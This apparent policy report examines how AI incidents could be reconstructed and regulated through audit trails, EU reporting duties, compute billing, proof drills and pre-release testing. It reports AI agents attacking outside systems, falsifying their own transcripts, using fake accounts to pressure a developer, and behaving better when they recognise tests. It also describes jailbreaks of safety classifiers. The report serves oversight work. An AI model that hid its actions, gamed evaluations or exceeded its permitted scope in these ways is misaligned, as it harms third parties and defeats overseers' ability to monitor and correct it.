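The table lists the main things that the developer and the software company could record in the invented hospital case.

| Record | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the May update was live that night | Whether the older version would have done the same |
| Safeguards in force | Which filters were on, and how strict they were | Whether stricter ones would have stopped the attack |
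| Release decision | Who approved the March release, on what evidence and conditions | Whether the evidence was true |
| User identity | Which account sent the requests | Who was behind the false name |
| Tool calls | Which commands went to the network scanner, and when | What the attacker did with other software |
| Outputs | What the model told the attacker | Whether the attacker made use of it |
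| Refusals and overrides | What the model or its filters blocked, and how somebody got past them | Whether staff noticed at the time |

Logs can also include refusals, which are easy to leave out because nothing seems to have happened. Suppose the model refused 40 requests from an attacker's account between one and two in the morning, then complied with the next. Staff or software watching the refusals would have had an hour's warning. Investigators could later compare the last refused request with the first successful one to find out what got past the safeguards.

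For a model that acts through tools, the commands usually matter more than the conversation, but even a complete list of commands may not show why the model issued them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into the system itself (such as dangerous material in its training data), its surroundings (such as hidden instructions on a web page) and errors of understanding. The assistant would have sent the scanner the same command whether the attacker asked it to scan the hospital, a web page contained hidden instructions, or it misread an innocent request about "our network". To tell these causes apart, investigators need everything the model read beforehand, documentation of the system, and details of the tools it could use. Public incident reports rarely contain any of this.

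### Two designs for an audit trail

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that gives each model, dataset and deployment a fixed identifier, so an investigator can find every event that concerns one of them. The entry for a waiver would record who granted it, why, which deployment it covers, any time limit, and the risk assessment it was based on.

They also describe an imaginary health system where an assistant drafts doctors' notes and some patients' follow-up care is late. To find out whether the assistant contributed, investigators would want to know how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any changes. The company that supplied the assistant may not know this, because doctors edit the drafts in the hospital's records, so an audit trail that covered only the developer would miss the most useful evidence.

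Ojewale and colleagues have built part of this design as a small open-source library. One component plugs into a widely used training toolkit and records when training starts, how the model scores and when the software saves a copy of the model. Another sits in front of a running model and logs the time and the hashes of each request and answer, so, like iSPIRT's AI Chain, it records mostly metadata. A third lets managers enter approvals and waivers, and a checking program finds the first altered entry.

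The library shows that programmers can add such records without rebuilding their systems. It doesn't encrypt the log or control who can read it, and it hasn't had a field trial. Ojewale and colleagues leave to later research how auditors would use a trail and whether having one changes anybody's behaviour. The question about behaviour matters most to anyone who hopes records will make developers careful.

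The Singapore Consensus, a statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concentrates on what agents do once they are running. Its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines auditability as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. It calls for logs of inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's written reasoning, including plans it considered and rejected. Ojewale and colleagues' trail would show who allowed the assistant to use a network scanner, while these logs would show why the assistant chose to use it that night, as far as its written reasoning reveals this.

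When several agents work together, Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. In the hospital case that would be the software company, which may be much smaller than the developer and know less about logging. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google's warning that logs can attract attackers because they contain users' requests and details of the tools.

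Companies have put some of this into practice. Alibaba Cloud, for example, logs each time somebody creates, changes or retrieves an agent's credentials. But most of the examples under this principle are companies' own guidelines or product features, not tests of whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident.

An agent also shouldn't be able to write its own log. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some agents successfully faked their own transcripts, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an October 2026 article from the Institute for Law & AI. The protections against later alteration wouldn't have helped, because the transcripts were false when the agents made them. Separate software that passes the agent's commands to its tools could keep a more reliable log, provided the agent couldn't bypass it.

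### Identifiers for agents

A log is more useful if outsiders can tell whose agent they are dealing with. Bengio and colleagues want each agent to carry a verifiable identifier and proof of who authorised it, for what purpose and for how long. If the maintenance assistant had identified itself to the hospital's network, staff could have found the software company in their own records and called it that night.

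Parts of this are already in use. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can check that a request came from the agent. Cloudflare has a similar scheme for verifying signed agents. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere.

Other parts are still proposals. Chinese regulators have called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and declared abilities, and a Chinese standards committee has begun work on a common identity code. Researchers have suggested extending the systems behind "log in with Google" buttons so that an agent could prove which person it was acting for. Agents that exist for only a few seconds are harder to identify, because software may create and delete thousands before anyone could register one.

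Identifiers work best for agents whose operators want websites to recognise them. They reveal little about a person who opened an account under a false name, and an attacker running a private copy of a model can leave the signature off. A website could refuse unsigned agents, but it would first have to distinguish them from human visitors.

### Logging and reporting duties in the EU

The EU AI Act's duty to keep logs and its duty to report incidents apply to different things. Article 12 requires applications that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot new risks, monitor the product after sale and oversee its operation. A frontier model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, so Article 12 may not cover even a very capable one.

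The makers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents under Article 73. In 2025 the European Commission said this duty would start in August 2026, but that November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including Article 12, by more than a year.

Article 55 separately requires frontier developers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't address this duty. The duty already applies. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, and it soon sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

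A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes commitments to report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause, and developers must keep the documents for at least five years. A developer could hardly write such a report without most of the records in the table above, so the reporting duty indirectly requires a good deal of logging.

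### RubyGems and the Australian portal

Two incidents in 2026 showed how uncertain the reporting duty is. In May, agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials, and the maintainers had to stop accepting new accounts. Nobody publicly connected the attack with OpenAI until September, when three outside researchers did so using evidence from the packages.

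*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises the evidence linking the attack to OpenAI. Many packages had "oai" in the name, author field or email address. They also used tricks similar to those of agents that had taken over a disused German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI began an investigation. LawAI's October article treats the RubyGems agents as OpenAI's.

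On June 18, an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems, including a page of statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10 by emailing a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained about the delay of nearly three months. The agency that received the email took four days after reading it to alert Australia's cyber intelligence service, and another week to ask OpenAI for details.

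OpenAI's records were evidently good enough to reveal the intrusion, but about eight weeks passed before anyone looked. Willison suggests two explanations for OpenAI's silence about RubyGems. Either it couldn't find the attack in its logs, or it knew and didn't tell the maintainers. The Australian discovery makes the first explanation a little less likely, though the August review may not have covered the agents involved in May.

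A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported the Australian breach to the AI Office. It did report the Hugging Face attack and the wiki incident, in which its agents had written about 18,000 posts. The wiki incident didn't fit neatly into the code's categories, though, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

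Whether OpenAI had to report RubyGems depends partly on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote it for finished AI products and never adapted it for the models those products are built on. LawAI thinks "property" here probably means physical objects. If so, a cyberattack that only damaged data might not count.

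The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". One of their examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. This seems to fit the rule's purpose, since a regulator would want to know that a model had broken into another company. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and they don't specify how severe a breach must be to count. The RubyGems packages tried to steal credentials, but Willison found it unclear whether they had succeeded.

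The duty may also depend on whether the model was on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident under the Act, including the internal model's part. If only unreleased models had taken part, a developer could have argued that it owed the AI Office no report.

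The company would decide this, and it also holds most of the facts. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) makes the same complaint about AI incidents generally. LawAI wants the AI Office to state that attacks by models and some near misses count. It also recommends that California require developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting them by not looking. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes rules that would cover training and internal use and specify which data developers must preserve. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

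### Who else has a record?

Outsiders could trace the attack without OpenAI's help because OpenAI did not control the RubyGems packages. A buyer's invoice similarly lets tax authorities check a seller without relying on the seller's own records. For AI, the most promising second record of computing is the cloud company's bill.

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 chips for a 30-day month. The cloud company meters 720,000 chip-hours (1,000 × 24 × 30). The developer's logs list training runs, tests and customer requests that add up to 600,000 chip-hours. The logs don't account for the remaining 120,000, which is a sixth of the total and enough to run all 1,000 chips for five days.

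The developer's logs don't account for all the chip hours it paid for, but the gap doesn't show what the chips were doing. They may have been idle, or running jobs that crashed before anybody logged them. The two companies may count hours differently, for example if the cloud company's meter starts when the developer reserves a chip and the developer's log starts when a program runs. The developer may also have trained or used a model that it wanted to keep off the record. If an inspector found that chips in similar data centres were idle 10% of the time, that would explain 72,000 of the missing hours and leave 48,000, equal to two days' use of every chip. The inspector could then ask for the cloud company's daily records to see whether the missing hours came in one block or in scattered minutes.

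A perfect match wouldn't prove much either, because the developer could label a secret training run as customer service and the total would still be 720,000. The cloud company wants payment for every hour and the developer doesn't want to overpay, so both have a reason to get the number of hours right, but neither has the same reason to check what the hours were for.

A developer that owns its data centres has no such counterparty. Its electricity supplier has a meter, but it covers the whole building, including the cooling. A cloud company that has invested in the developer, or depends on it for much of its income, is less independent of the developer than the miller was of the baker. A regulator could require the owner of a large data centre to install meters that an outside firm reads, though this would cost money and give that firm access to a sensitive site.

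Cloud companies could at least record who rents their chips. In a 2023 paper for GovAI, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require computing providers to check their customers' identities, much as banks do. That would help find a developer nobody had heard of, but it wouldn't reveal what a known developer was training.

Business customers are better placed to check how a model behaves. The software company in the hospital case could log every request it sent to the developer, along with the time, the model version and the answer. After the attack, each company would have a reason to blame the other, so neither could easily delete an awkward entry that the other had kept. Before an attack, however, both might prefer to keep few records, since either could end up in court.

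A payment firm knows less about the model but may know more about the attacker. A bank has usually checked a cardholder's identity, so a payment could lead from the false name to a real one, although a stolen card would lead to another victim.

A second set of records also has to exist in enough detail before anyone needs it. In February 2026, a missing setting stopped OpenAI from writing some audit logs for users of its programming interface. OpenAI began to investigate after customers complained, and fixed the fault in a little over two hours (OpenAI 2026). It then asked its cloud provider, Microsoft Azure, for detailed records of changes to the database, but Azure had none. OpenAI's own backup system hadn't kept the full history either, so OpenAI had to fill the gap from other data. This fault was an accident that OpenAI disclosed itself, but a regulator investigating a deliberate gap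 would have run into the same problem.

### What the records miss

Open-weight models are the largest gap in what can be recorded. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so some very capable models run on machines whose owners have no duty to log anything. Stolen weights create the same problem. A hash can show that a file is an exact copy of a known model, but even slight retraining changes the hash. Bengio and colleagues list better ways of tracing altered models as a research priority, which suggests that current methods are not reliable enough.

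Internal use is easier to record because the developer controls the machines, but outsiders have fewer ways to check the records, since no customer has a copy of the request and there is often no payment. The Australian breach was found in a review of training and testing, so it could have gone undetected under a rule that required logs only for released models.

Privacy also limits what can be recorded. Ojewale and colleagues would keep as little personal material as possible in the main log, with references to fuller records under stricter access, and would log every time someone looks at them. A company still has to decide how long to keep the fuller records. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, it can't reconstruct an intrusion that it notices after eight weeks, like the Australian one, but keeping everybody's conversations for a year creates a vast store of confidential material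 that thieves and officials could go after. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary chats early and keep tool calls for longer, since commands to outside systems are more dangerous and usually less intimate. Staff could also preserve an account's records once it came under suspicion.

Logs of reasoning have become less reliable as well. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). An audit trail can record only the reasoning a model writes out, so investigators may have to infer its reasons from its actions.

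### Proof drills

A company may not discover what is missing from its records until it needs them. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes "proof drills" to find these gaps earlier. A team takes one recent case in which AI affected the outcome and tries to reconstruct it within a time limit. An outside reviewer must be able to follow the resulting file from beginning to end.

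The file has four parts. The first is a timestamped record of the system's inputs and outputs, what people changed and what happened next. The second shows the model version, instructions and settings in use, along with approvals for any important changes. The third lists the sources of the information that shaped the result. The fourth identifies the person responsible and lists the checks made at the time and any later corrections.

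Bouzoukas suggests starting with a 72-hour limit for producing the file and shortening or lengthening it depending on the risk. A company that can't produce the file has a weakness that must be fixed before another drill, but it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

A drill takes less effort than a full audit, though it takes engineers, lawyers and managers away from other work for a few days. One drill is weak evidence of how common a problem is. If a company can't reconstruct 10% of its cases, a drill on one random case has a 10% chance of finding a failure, while a year of monthly drills has about a 72% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^12). The examiner should choose the cases, because a company would be tempted to pick one that is easy to reconstruct.

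Bouzoukas proposes the drill but gives no results from trials. As described, it starts with a case the company already knows about, so it wouldn't find an event that nobody had logged. An examiner could fix this by starting from someone else's record. For RubyGems, the examiner could have taken one of the packages from May and asked OpenAI to find the agent that made it.

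## Do tests before release predict what a model will do?

A proof drill starts with something a model has already done, but an examiner deciding whether to allow a release has only the model, a few weeks and a set of tests. Those tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability. They are worse at showing that it lacks one, and they poorly predict how it will behave later with tools and users the examiner has never seen.

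### What a failed attempt proves

A model that breaks into a practice network once has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been unlucky or badly set up by the examiner. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts (an invented figure) would fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The examiner might then pass it, even though a criminal who ran it 1,000 times would almost certainly get in.

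Test results depend on the tester's budget as well as on luck. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Its researchers tested models on simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to attack from start to finish. They varied how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each attempt could use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no extra skill from the person running the model. An examiner who stops at 10 million tokens will therefore underestimate what a richer attacker could do with the same model.

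Tests also become less informative once a model solves nearly every task, because a much better model can then score only slightly higher. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have reached that point, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that such abilities are getting harder to measure just as they are improving faster.

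Harder tasks would help, but they take longer. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that AI agents could already finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify, but were weaker on other work. The US executive order offers examiners at most 30 days' access, which is too short to repeat many tasks of that size or to wait for human experts to attempt them for comparison.

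### Models that recognise a test

Even a long and well-funded test may mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models do this, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. The models tested are now more than a year old.

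A model's ability to recognise tests becomes a problem when it leads the model to behave better in them than it otherwise would. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. It recognises nine tests in ten and mistakes one real task in ten for a test. The examiner would see it misbehave in 2.9% of tests (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%), while customers would see it misbehave in 18.1% of real tasks (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1%).

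Nobody knows the real figures for current models, and a dispute in October showed how hard they are to find. AISI had tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

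XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were aware of being tested. If two expert teams can disagree about this after examining the same behaviour, a licensing body would struggle to settle it before a deadline.

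The number of runs mattered too. If each run had a 21% chance of going wrong (nine in 43), an examiner who did only ten runs would have seen none go wrong about 10% of the time. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. That protects outsiders, who never agreed to take part, but makes the test less like the conditions customers will create.

Anthropic had its own incidents, in which models got into other organisations' systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the real internet. If a model had known the targets were real, it might have stopped, or it might have been more careful to hide what it was doing.

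Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff came across in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Staff then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as bad.

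That January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, and cautioned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened some of the results. The review could not consider the January break-in because no one had noticed it yet. The test records contained evidence of what the model had done, but the people running the test failed to look.

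Some researchers think the problem will soon get much worse. An OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. On this view, future tests will add almost nothing, and models will seem safe whether or not they are. That may be too pessimistic, because the model that was supposedly hiding its bad behaviour still showed it in nine of 43 runs, and testers can still disguise tests as ordinary work or replay real users' requests. But the concern is a good reason to trust a clean result less than a bad one.

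### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A developer can also put safeguards around a dangerous ability, and those need testing too. AISI found universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). But finding them was getting harder. The time its experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, had even stronger safeguards, but the government still made the company withdraw it three days later.

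Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its safeguards. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless.

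The company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations then spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). No one found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower ones and would probably find a universal one eventually.

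Anthropic released both models on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model.

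CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refused more innocent programming requests. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and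 Fable 5 returned on July 1.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Bove (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) called the result a "fragile truce".

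It seems fair to say that the tests before release were roughly right, but that nobody had agreed what result was good enough. The tests predicted that no one would quickly find a universal jailbreak, and that still held when Anthropic brought the model back. They had not ruled out narrow jailbreaks, and Amazon's researchers found one almost at once that thousands of hours of work had missed. This suggests that no examiner can match the ingenuity of everyone who gets access after a launch.

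Anthropic thinks the government misunderstood a minor finding. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

The government has explained its order much less. Its letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic says officials described their evidence only verbally. The best argument for the order is that nobody could be sure within three days how far the weakness extended, and a hosted model can be restored once somebody has checked. The government also gained a better classifier and a set of commitments. But Anthropic reported on the evening of the order that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and officials could have asked for that comparison before they acted.

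Most of these technical facts come from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. It reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This would be more persuasive if CAISI said so itself and published its results.

The order worked as a recall, taking both models out of use within hours, but it was blunt. Defenders lost their best tool along with any attackers, and a rule about nationality had little to do with a weakness in the safeguards. The order would not have worked for models with open weights.

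Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes making the next such decision less improvised by using a scale of jailbreak severity, which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first criterion. A licensing body would need something like this before it could tell developers what they had to pass, though it would be odd to let the companies write it alone.

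A classifier that scores well in tests still needs monitoring after release. If it blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. (Anthropic says that what gets through in this case isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.) A developer can notice the failed attempts and stop that person, but only if it keeps logs. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, though some customers disliked it.

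Safeguards can also fail without any attacker. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological dangers for eleven months, and it raised its earlier estimate of that risk. Testing the classifiers before release wouldn't have helped unless somebody had kept checking what they covered.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

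An approval body would probably read the developer's account and decide whether to believe it, rather than run every test itself. METR did much the same in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that argument on several claims. It says, for example, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the company's tests are unlikely to have missed severe misalignment (a persistent tendency to pursue aims the developer doesn't want). If a model did act on such aims, the report says, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It rates this risk "low" overall, up from "very low" in the previous report.

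Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR could also interview staff and get written answers to its questions.

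METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It thought the models were safe mainly because they weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to their training or the safeguards around them. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that the public version left out also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

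So a regulator who asked only whether the model was safe would have heard "probably" and might have approved it. The regulator would have been more worried after asking how long that answer would hold, because a safety argument based on what a model can't do gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

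For that later assessment, METR saw far more of Anthropic's private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers mostly had to take them on trust. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

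In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks discussion of auditing and verification has moved faster than the science. Like Khan, Cotra sees no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, and adds that a model may score well only because training taught it to do well on that kind of test. If so, giving the examiner more access will help less than supporters of approval hope, though it would still help with simpler questions, such as whether the monitoring works.

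In its June progress report, METR found it more promising to assess misalignment risk across a whole company at regular intervals than to assess one model at release. This approach would cover models the company has not released. It would not stop a dangerous release between assessments, so someone worried mainly about open weights would still want a check on each release.

### Volkswagen and the 737 MAX

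Certification in older industries goes back decades and has sometimes failed badly. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during a test, but on the road some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. American regulators approved these cars year after year from 2008 because every car they tested passed.

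The fraud came to light because engineers at West Virginia University tested the cars in ordinary use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had hired them to drive diesel cars carrying portable measuring equipment. They weren't looking for a cheat, but their 2014 report found one Volkswagen at 15 to 35 times the limit and another at 5 to 20 times.

California's regulators and the US Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a repair that made little difference. It did not admit what it had done until September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The approval process had let the earlier cars onto the road, but the threat of withholding approval later made the company confess. Internal records mattered mostly afterwards, when prosecutors were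 working out who was responsible, and by then some employees had destroyed documents.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose, so there were people who knew about it and code to find. But an AI model may learn to act differently in tests without anyone intending it, and its developer may know as little about this as the regulator. The West Virginia method still carries over quite well to AI. An examiner could compare a model's behavior in official tests with its behavior on a sample of real customers' requests, if someone has kept those requests.

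The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX failed in a different way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The plane's new MCAS software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, and some FAA officials who had reviewed the earlier version didn't know about the change. A House committee's 2020 investigation concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that its authorised employees had conflicts of interest.

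In October 2018 a MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The flight recorder soon showed that a faulty sensor had made the software push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying, even after its analysis that December suggested there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the plane the next day, and the United States followed two days after that.

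No AI developer is required to keep a record as good as a flight recorder's. The plane's recorder showed the cause within weeks of the first crash, but the people who could have grounded the plane read the evidence and decided to wait. The FAA finally got the fault corrected by using its power to withdraw approval. It kept the plane on the ground for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors and the agency had approved new training for pilots.

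After Boeing's late change to MCAS, as after the May update in the invented hospital case, the public got a different version from the one the examiner had assessed. Because outside experts are scarce, an approval body for AI would also have to rely heavily on the developers' own staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. It could at least choose a few tests at random and repeat them itself.

### What an imperfect test is good for

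Tests can be worth running even if they make mistakes. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and tests catch three of them but also wrongly hold back ten of the 95 safe ones. The regulator stops 13 models, most of them harmless, which is a real drawback. But only two of the 87 models it approves are dangerous, or 2.3% instead of the 5% there would be without the tests.

Whether that is worth having depends partly on how others respond to a certificate. If customers drop their own precautions because a model was approved, and each of the two remaining models then does twice as much harm, total harm falls by a fifth instead of three-fifths. Something like this happened with the MAX, when aviation authorities around the world largely relied on the FAA's judgement. A regulator could reduce this effect by publishing what it did and didn't test, instead of only a pass.

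Tests before release also make developers investigate their models. Anthropic did much of its work on Fable 5's safeguards because it was about to release the model, and METR could criticise the company's risk assessment only because Anthropic had produced one. The safeguards work and the risk assessment were mostly voluntary, and a company under less scrutiny might have done neither. A legal duty to test would also apply to that company, though it might do only the minimum.

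Results from tests before release can also help investigators after an incident. Suppose that in the hospital case, the model broke into one of 20 practice networks in the February tests, and that when investigators reran the same tests on the updated version after the June attack, it broke into six. That would be good evidence that the May update made the model more dangerous, which the order of events in a log could not show by itself.

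## Can penalties after the event prevent catastrophic harm?

If the rerun tests show that the May update made the model more dangerous, the hospital has a better chance of making the developer pay. A developer that expected to be sued might have tested the update more carefully in May. The Trump administration is counting on this effect. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. That is plausible for a break-in at one hospital but much less so for a catastrophe, because the developer couldn't pay for the damage, and better records do little to change that.

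### Shavell's four factors

The standard comparison of liability with safety regulation is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1983; published in a law journal in 1984). It names four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies know more than the government, because each can choose the precautions that suit its own case. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. AI developers know more about their own models, but there are few enough developers that a regulator could examine each one. Their knowledge of catastrophic risks is also poor, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest, and the government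 may have intelligence that they lack. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows that liability works even less well when companies underestimate a danger that the regulator understands.

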